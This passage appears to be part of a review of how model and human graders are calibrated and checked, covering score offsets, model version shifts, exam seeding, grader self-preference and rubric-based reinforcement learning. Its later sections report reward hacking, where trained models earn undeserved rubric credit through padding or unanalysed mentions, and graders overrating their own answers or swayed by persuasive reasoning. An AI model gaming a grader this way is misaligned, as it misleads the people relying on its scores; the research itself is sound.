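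When Sunkavalli asked the models for one overall score instead of five on the same Brazilian essays, severity shifted by as much as 0.79 standard deviations for one model and 0.41 in the opposite direction for another. So an offset estimated with one rubric format can make essay scores worse under a different one.

### How many scored essays are enough

Kucia and colleagues calculated how many human-scored essays it takes to show that a grader is biased at all. For each combination of model, criterion, prompt and part of the data, they started with five essays and added five at a time until a 95% confidence interval for the average gap between the model's scores and the human scores excluded zero.

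| Collection | Combinations | Median number of essays | 90th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays, one overall score | 20 | 10 | 176 | 1,460 |
| Learners' essays, six criteria | 120 | 5 | 5 | 85 |
| Learners' essays, three criteria | 60 | 5 | 176 | 650 |

In two of the 60 combinations in the last row, even the whole collection didn't reveal a bias. The smallest figures are optimistic, because an interval based on five essays tends to be too narrow and repeated checking makes a false positive more likely.

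The wide range has a simple explanation. If the gaps between model and human scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of essays needed to detect an average gap of $g$ is roughly

$$N \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{g}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, detecting a gap of 0.4 takes about 15 essays and detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 1,000. The figure of 1,460 comes from Llama 3.1 70B, whose average gap on the school essays was −0.05 with the full rubric. A bias that takes that many essays to detect is usually too small to matter.

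Detecting a bias takes fewer essays than measuring it precisely. With the same standard deviation, 15 essays can show that a grader is too severe, but the size of the offset remains uncertain by about 0.4 points either way. Narrowing that to 0.1 points takes about 250 essays.

### Matching the human average through the prompt

One can also rewrite the prompt until the model's average score matches the human average, instead of correcting scores afterwards. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. In the study, DeepSeek-V3.2 rated 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, from 1 to 10 using ten different prompts. Three to five human reviewers also rated each paper. The table shows four of the prompts.

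| Prompt | Average gap to human rating | Standard deviation of gaps | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and review form only | +1.46 | 1.157 | 0.377 |
| Standard review | +1.33 | 1.127 | 0.423 |
| Be selective, choose the lower rating when undecided | +0.20 | 1.153 | 0.387 |
| The same, plus past score patterns and an instruction to lower the first rating | +0.05 | 1.183 | 0.321 |

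The last prompt had the model form a preliminary rating and then usually take off about one point, or up to two for noticeable weaknesses. Its average score came closest to the human average, but its ranking was the worst of all ten. The prompt changed several things at once, so the rule for lowering scores may not be the only cause of the poor ranking.

Subtracting 1.33 points from every rating from the standard prompt would have worked better than using either strict prompt. This brings the average gap to zero, leaves the rank correlation at 0.423, and gives a typical error of 1.13 points, compared with 1.17 and 1.18 for the strict prompts. A conference that only wants to remove leniency should therefore pick the prompt that ranks best and subtract the average gap with a program.

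Correcting scores across all subjects can leave errors in individual subjects. After Qin and colleagues applied linear equating to the ratings of four models across all subjects, all four still rated papers on learning theory too low, by 0.36 to 0.62 points on average, while papers on AI ethics and society were rated too high.

Automatic prompt tuning has a similar weakness. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, used software that rewrote grading prompts to minimise error on examples another language model had written to fit target scores. On real work with expert scores, the tuned prompts did worse than a single plain rubric, often because they had overfitted to the artificial examples.

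### When the grading model changes

A company that offers a model over the internet can replace or withdraw it, and any correction made for that model is then lost. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

| Change of model | Shift in average score (points of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
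| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see scores fall by about three quarters of a standard deviation even if the students' writing hadn't changed. Recalibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removes the false decline on average, and in 95% of cases the remaining error is at most 13 points.

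Detecting such a change takes less work. If both versions grade the same 20 essays, a simple paired test detects four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift requires about 100 essays. This check needs the old version's scores but no human scores. It is wise to save the old scores in case that version becomes unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did during the study.

Changing the version of a grading model can alter more than its average score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of open models on 348 machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no constant could convert one set of scores into the other. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still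 wrote specific reasons for each proposal, and its lists of defects distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones, but these differences hardly affected its scores.

Zhang and Yang suggest running about 200 test gradings before a new version goes into use and asking three questions in order.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new version still separate good work from bad? | More than half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed work score nearly the same | Withhold the new version |
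| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree less on ranking than two runs of either version do | Rescore the old work, or keep the old version |
| Has only the level changed? | More than 10% of decisions at the cutscore change | Recalibrate |

These thresholds are provisional because the researchers chose them after seeing much of their data. A later test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 went reasonably well. The check indicated that recalibration was needed, and recalibrating reduced the share of changed decisions on a larger set of proposals from 33% to 19%.

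In practice, a change in the level of scores is hard to separate from a change in their order. Zhang and Yang describe the Qwen update as mainly a change of level, but 37% of the proposals rated in the top 30% dropped out of that group, about 12 percentage points more than when the same version ran again. A conversion fitted to all the proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in individual score changes. Recalibration can therefore make two year groups comparable on average while individual students' scores still depend on the model version.

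Two of Sunkavalli's five changes made scores more generous, and so did the Qwen update, so this evidence doesn't support the common expectation that newer models grade more strictly. Newer models aren't always more accurate either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on four collections of human-labelled judgements and found no reliable improvement from any release to the next.

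### Checks on human markers during live marking

Exam boards have long had the same problem with human examiners, whose standards can shift as they mark. For on-screen marking in England, the official guidance *How GCSE and A Level marking works* describes a method called seeding. Senior examiners choose some real answers before marking starts and agree a mark for each. The software then mixes these "seeds" at random into the answers each examiner marks.

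Examiners don't know which answers are seeds. According to the education magazine Tes, a marker who gives a seed an unacceptable mark can't continue with that question until a team leader has talked to them. After too many failures, the board may permanently remove the marker from the question and have their work marked again. For paper scripts, a senior examiner checks a sample instead. At the Welsh exam board WJEC, the sample is 25 scripts from the first third of an examiner's work (*Marking of examination scripts*). If the marking is inaccurate, the board can adjust the marks or have a senior examiner re-mark the scripts.

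These remedies closely resemble Zhang and Yang's. Statistical scaling, which adjusts the marks, suits an examiner who is consistently too generous. If an examiner is erratic, the scripts need to be marked again, because no adjustment can restore the right order. Exam boards also scale teachers' coursework marks if a check finds them too strict or too generous.

Seeding catches large errors better than small, steady leniency. If the board accepts any mark within two of the agreed one, an examiner who is always one mark too generous passes every seed while inflating every script. To detect this bias, the board has to average the signed differences between the examiner's marks and the agreed marks over many seeds. If those differences have a standard deviation of two marks, their average over 8 seeds has a standard error of 0.7 marks, which is too large to reveal a one-mark bias reliably. With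 50 seeds, the standard error falls to 0.28.

Seeds are easy to use with a model grader, which can score them repeatedly without fatigue. Unlike blank or perfect answer sheets, they also test scoring in the middle of the scale, where most pass/fail decisions fall.

Some boards have two examiners mark the same long essay independently, according to Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory*. Double marking exposes disagreement between examiners but not a bias they share, as the German rater pairs showed. With model graders, this weakness is severe if the second marker is the same model. Yang and colleagues had a small Qwen3 model vote on which of two answers was better. Its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because the votes nearly always shared the same mistakes. Mixing different models helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. Sunkavalli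 found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no closer to human scores.

### Forced distributions and calibration meetings

Some employers deal with inflated ratings by fixing how many people get each score. Suppose a company rates staff from 1 to 5 and requires every team of ten to have two 5s, six 3s and two 1s. Every team then averages 3, and inflation seems to have disappeared.

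A forced distribution fixes every team's average rating at 3, so the average contains no information about performance. Ratings are on average one point too low in a strong team that deserves a 4, and one point too high in a weak team that deserves a 2. Average leniency across the two teams is zero, so the company's statistics hide the inflation in the weak team. A forced distribution is in effect equipercentile mapping with an invented reference. It would correct the ratings only if every team had the same mix of performance, which is unlikely in groups of ten.

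Public exams in England avoid this. Ofqual (2026) states that there is no quota for grades and no cap on top grades. Exam boards set the grade boundaries each year after the exams, because some papers are harder than others. Adjusting the boundaries could also correct for leniency that all the markers share, as long as the people who set them look at the quality of the scripts and not just the marks.

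In calibration meetings, a gentler alternative, managers compare their intended ratings and revise them before telling employees. If the group starts with example cases that have agreed ratings, the meeting resembles frame-of-reference training, which makes raters more accurate. Without such examples, managers can only move their ratings closer to one another's or, as in the accountability experiments, toward whatever the most senior person in the room seems to want.

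To find out whether a meeting or a new quota has made ratings more accurate and not just lower, a company could have its managers rate a few recorded performances before and after the change, and compare their ratings with ones that experts have already agreed on. If the managers' ratings after the change are lower than the experts', the managers have gone from rating too leniently to rating too harshly.

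## Answers that earn undeserved credit under a rubric

Even a well-calibrated grader can give too many marks when an answer meets the wording of a criterion but lacks the quality behind it. Suppose a health exam gives one mark for "states that flu is caused by a virus", and two students write:

- "Flu is caused by a virus, so antibiotics won't help, because they act on bacteria."
- "Flu is caused by a virus, so start antibiotics as soon as possible."

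Both students get the mark, although the second one's advice is wrong. The grader applied the criterion correctly, but the criterion's author wrongly assumed that anyone who knew the fact would also understand what follows from it.

A better criterion would be "explains why antibiotics don't help against flu". The second answer doesn't meet it, but a careless grader might still give the mark because the answer mentions viruses and antibiotics. Undeserved credit can therefore come from the original criterion even when the grader is strict, and a better criterion won't prevent it if the grader checks only the topic.

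### Graders that overrate their own answers

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether model graders are more generous to their own text. Twelve models wrote answers, then graded their own and one another's, one criterion at a time. In two of the three collections, a computer program can check every criterion, so the correct grades don't depend on taste. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems, for which the graders judged whether the code passed each of 5,685 tests. For the third collection, the medical conversations in HealthBench, a majority vote of five models served as the reference.

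The table shows how often five of the graders marked an unmet criterion as met. The first figure is for the grader's own answers and the second is for answers by models from other families.

| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22% / 15% | 38% / 2% | 8% / 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% / 37% | 30% / 17% | 3% / 3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 80% / 62% | 6% / 8% | 10% / 9% |
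| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% / 71% | 78% / 58% | 17% / 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95% / 88% | 52% / 51% | 38% / 34% |

GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own. But its code failed only 337 tests, so the extra passes raised its pass rate by about two percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick was only 1.3 times as likely to do so, but its code failed 2,095 tests, and the extra passes raised its rate by about seven points. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much a score is inflated. General leniency can also matter more than self-preference. For example, when Gemma 3 27B graded unrelated models, it missed 88% of the instructions they had failed to follow.

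Self-preference isn't universal, as the Llama figures for HealthBench show. Lin found no sign that graders favored their own model family or rewarded length on the Taiwanese exam questions.

Pombal and colleagues compared how GPT-5 graded its own code and code by three other strong models, using only tests that both GPT-5 and the other model had failed. GPT-5 passed its own failures 5 to 12 times as often as theirs, so the gap is unlikely to arise only because strong models make subtle mistakes that any grader would miss. A model may also misunderstand a problem when it writes the code and again when it grades. This explanation is harder to rule out, and it would make the inflated score a repeated mistake and not a preference. However, when nine of the models had to guess which answers were their own, self-preference on the coding tests appeared only for the answers they recognised. This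 suggests that repeated mistakes don't fully explain the inflated scores.

On HealthBench, after an adjustment for each grader's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points out of 100 above the reference, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points above. Differences of this size could change the ranking of closely matched models. Examination boards face this problem mainly when students submit text written by a chatbot.

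A panel of graders can reduce self-preference but doesn't eliminate it, because its members sometimes mark the same failed criteria as met. A majority vote of five models from different families cut GPT-5's ratio on the coding tests from 20 to about 4. On IFEval, none of the reductions for individual models was statistically significant, and more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference. When it is known which model wrote an answer, the simplest precaution is to choose a grader from another family.

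### Persuasive reasoning in the answer

Answers often come with an explanation, which can help a grader find an error or lead it to accept one. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge the answers that Qwen3-8B, a small model, gave to 500 factual questions from a public collection. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. The graders had no official answers and saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning Qwen3-8B had written before giving it.

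| Grader | Passed, answer only | Passed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% |

All five graders were too generous when they saw only the answers. Also seeing the reasoning made the weaker graders even more generous, while DeepSeek and Claude used it to find errors. Claude became slightly too strict, as its false passes fell from 22.0% to 5.8% of all answers but its false fails rose from 2.2% to 10.2%.

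When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every grader, including the strong ones, passed more answers after seeing the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks convincing even when its answer is wrong.

They also tested how much smooth writing affects the pass rate. In a set where 44.8% of the answers were right, they inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, and DeepSeek's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. The answers had not changed, so DeepSeek was failing nearly all the correct ones. With the same statements at the end instead, Qwen3-8B still passed 86.0%. The graders were evidently judging the flow of the argument as well as the answer.

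None of these graders had a rubric or wrote reasons before the verdict, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary rubric grading. The rationalisation study found a similar effect from padding and a confident tone, which swayed more verdicts when the prompt listed criteria. If a criterion concerns only the final answer, a program can remove the explanation before grading, or the grader can compare the answer with an official one. If the explanation itself earns marks, the grader has to read it, which makes a weak grader risky.

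### When a model trains on rubric scores

Developers also use rubric scores to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many rounds of this can teach the model to write better answers or to write answers that the grader overrates, which researchers call reward hacking.

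*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. Nobody can observe true quality directly, so researchers compare the score with an independent measure. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps by having a stronger model from another family grade the same answers. If one grader were simply five points more generous than the other, the gap between their scores would stay at five points throughout training, so a widening gap is a sign of reward hacking.

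#### Mistakes by the grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, as the training grader, and others used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the Qwen model had just started getting credit for. They counted a credit as wrong only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

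With the weak grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 with the weak grader and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, they were still rising at the end.

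Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about one in ten medical criteria, compared with one in twenty for GPT-OSS-120B. A calibration check at that point would have missed most of the later problem, because training changes the answers in whatever way earns credit. The same grader therefore needs checking again on answers from later in training.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why each of 53,447 credits was wrong, and grouped the descriptions:

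- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer had only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the grader credited something that the answer only implied or left out.
- In 29.4%, the answer mentioned a related idea or the right topic but did not make the required point.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the different kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting a criterion that joins two requirements with "and" should prevent some of the first kind, since the grader then has to give a verdict on each part.

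#### Gaps in the rubric

Training with a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, did not solve the whole problem. Strong models that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while strong models without the rubric preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured a much larger divergence in medicine. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on checklists of medical criteria, with the usual weighted sum as the score, and then tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set was specific to each conversation, like the training checklists. The other set, which was not used in training, was written by physicians to check whether an answer gets the main decision right for the patient.

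| Qwen3-4B | Conversation-specific criteria | Physicians' criteria on the main decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training | 32.1 | 26.0 |

Reporting only the first column would make the model look better than the full results do. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One of them required that the response not bury the referral in verbose text.

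Cutting the answers by 42% left the second score unchanged, so length was not the main cause. The way the score adds up seems more important. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming a concrete medical item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model can therefore gain more from small additions than it loses by leaving out the most important advice.

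The 28-point fall isn't a direct medical judgment, because a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria. But two other models, judging without a rubric, also chose the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. In creative and practical writing, though, both judges nearly always chose the trained model's answers, and in science they disagreed with each other.

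Scoring each aspect of quality separately can give an early warning of undeserved credit. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubrics into such aspects and found that some got worse as the total score rose. Neither the separate scores nor the total will reflect faults that no criterion covers.

### Subtracting marks and grouping criteria

Subtracting marks for faults such as burying urgent advice is an incomplete remedy, because an answer can win back a two-point deduction with two easy one-point items. Pombal and colleagues also found slightly more self-preference on negative criteria than on positive ones, with the odds of a grader overrating its own answer about 8% higher.

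*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a stricter rule. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out dangerous causes and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's marks only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's marks, such as delaying urgent care.

Suppose a group has four criteria worth one mark each. Simple addition gives one mark for each criterion met, while the group rule gives four marks if all are met and none otherwise. Under the group rule, if a model meets each of the other three criteria half the time, independently, then meeting the fourth adds 4 × 0.5³, or half a mark, on average. If it always meets the other three, meeting the fourth adds all four marks. The group rule therefore rewards completing the whole task over meeting only the easy criteria.

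The table shows how the same edits to an answer changed the score under three rules.

| Edit | Simple addition | Same criteria, grouped | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The failure clauses heavily penalized the needless test, but deleting the key advice still lowered the score surprisingly little. After training with this version, the model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. It had scored 54.1 before training and 26.0 after training with simple addition, so this version recovered a little over a third of the loss. The conversation-specific score rose to 35.0, so the gain did not come from writing less complete answers.

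A simpler alternative, in which the grader kept the full list of criteria but gave one overall score, did about as well. The model recovered nearly 40% of the loss. This supports a limited version of Sadler's argument for overall judgement, at least for medical advice, where one bad decision can outweigh many good details.

Like a cap on a required criterion, grouping criteria makes a grader's mistakes more serious, because a grader that wrongly denies one criterion can take away the whole group's marks. In an exam, that would remove some inflation but also fail some students who deserved to pass.

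### Credit only for the right reason

Another remedy is to give credit only when the answer also states the right reason. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, applied this rule to model graders instead of students. The graders were supposed to catch answers that cited a document that a newer one had replaced. Any objection to such an answer counted as a catch under the loose rule, while the strict rule required the grader to say that the cited document was no longer in force.

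| Grader and task | Any objection | Right reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B, Indian solar regulations | 62% | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B, Indian solar regulations | 76% | 24% |
| Gemma 4 26B, internet standards | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5, internet standards | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, internet standards | 79% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, internet standards, citation only | 100% | 46% |

The large drops on the solar regulations deserve little weight, and Shah and colleagues don't rely on them. People who checked the answer key reached a different outcome on 18 of 60 cases, and the researchers removed those cases. The checkers judged only 57% of the remaining "correct" answers they reviewed to be correct. The key for the internet standards came from their publisher and is much more reliable. On those standards, the strict rule made almost no difference when graders could read summaries of both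 the old and the new document.

The last row shows that the rule is most useful where vague objections or lucky guesses would otherwise earn marks. In a pilot with 24 faults, Gemini saw only the citation and objected to every faulty answer, but gave the right reason for only 11. A student who suspects an error but doesn't know what it is could do the same.

The rule is also hard to apply. On 50 replies about the solar regulations, a person and the scoring program agreed on only 35 (70%), although the researchers had planned to require 95% agreement. Most of the disagreements were about whether a reply had named the wrong clause or given the wrong reason. An exam that uses the rule needs examples of acceptable reasons, and markers should first try the rule on real answers. A weak model grader may not apply it at all, since many of the credits GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave were for criteria that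 already required an explanation.

A model can give the right reason by guessing. Qwen 2.5 32B correctly gave "replaced" as the reason for 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also gave that reason for 43 of 48 citations that were still valid on the date in question. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, one of them an answer that should pass, cut these false alarms to 5. An exam can reveal the same habit in students by including some questions where nothing is wrong.

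### Students who write to a published rubric

Teachers often publish the rubric before an assignment, partly so that students can aim at its criteria too. A student who reads "consider the strongest objection" may look for one and write a better essay. Another student may add a paragraph that begins "Some people disagree", answer a weak objection, and get the same mark for that criterion.

Nagl reports that students perform better when they use rubrics as a guide while learning, but the medical training experiment shows that higher marks under a published rubric don't necessarily mean better work. Nagl also notes that grades for legal writing rise with length and legal jargon. Longer answers may contain more analysis, so this correlation doesn't prove that markers reward padding, but it does give students a reason to pad their answers.

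Students usually have little chance to learn a particular grader's mistakes, because they get a few marked assignments rather than the thousands of scored attempts a model gets in training. They have more chance if they can practise without limit on the same model that will grade the exam. Nagl concludes that no model grader that uses a rubric is yet robust to manipulation. A school could offer one model for practice and have people or a different model mark the exam.

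How a learner uses the standard may matter too. In the medical experiment, a model that learned by imitating example answers did better on the physicians' criteria than the untrained model, while one that learned from rubric scores did much worse. Students may learn differently from language models, but this result is a reason to publish good sample answers along with the rubric.

To find out whether a published rubric improves students' essays, a school could give it to a random half of the students before they write. Markers would score all the essays with the rubric, and other experienced readers, who had not seen the rubric or the marks, would rank them by overall quality. If the students with the rubric did better on both measures, their work probably improved, but if they gained only on the rubric score, they had mostly learned how to earn its marks.
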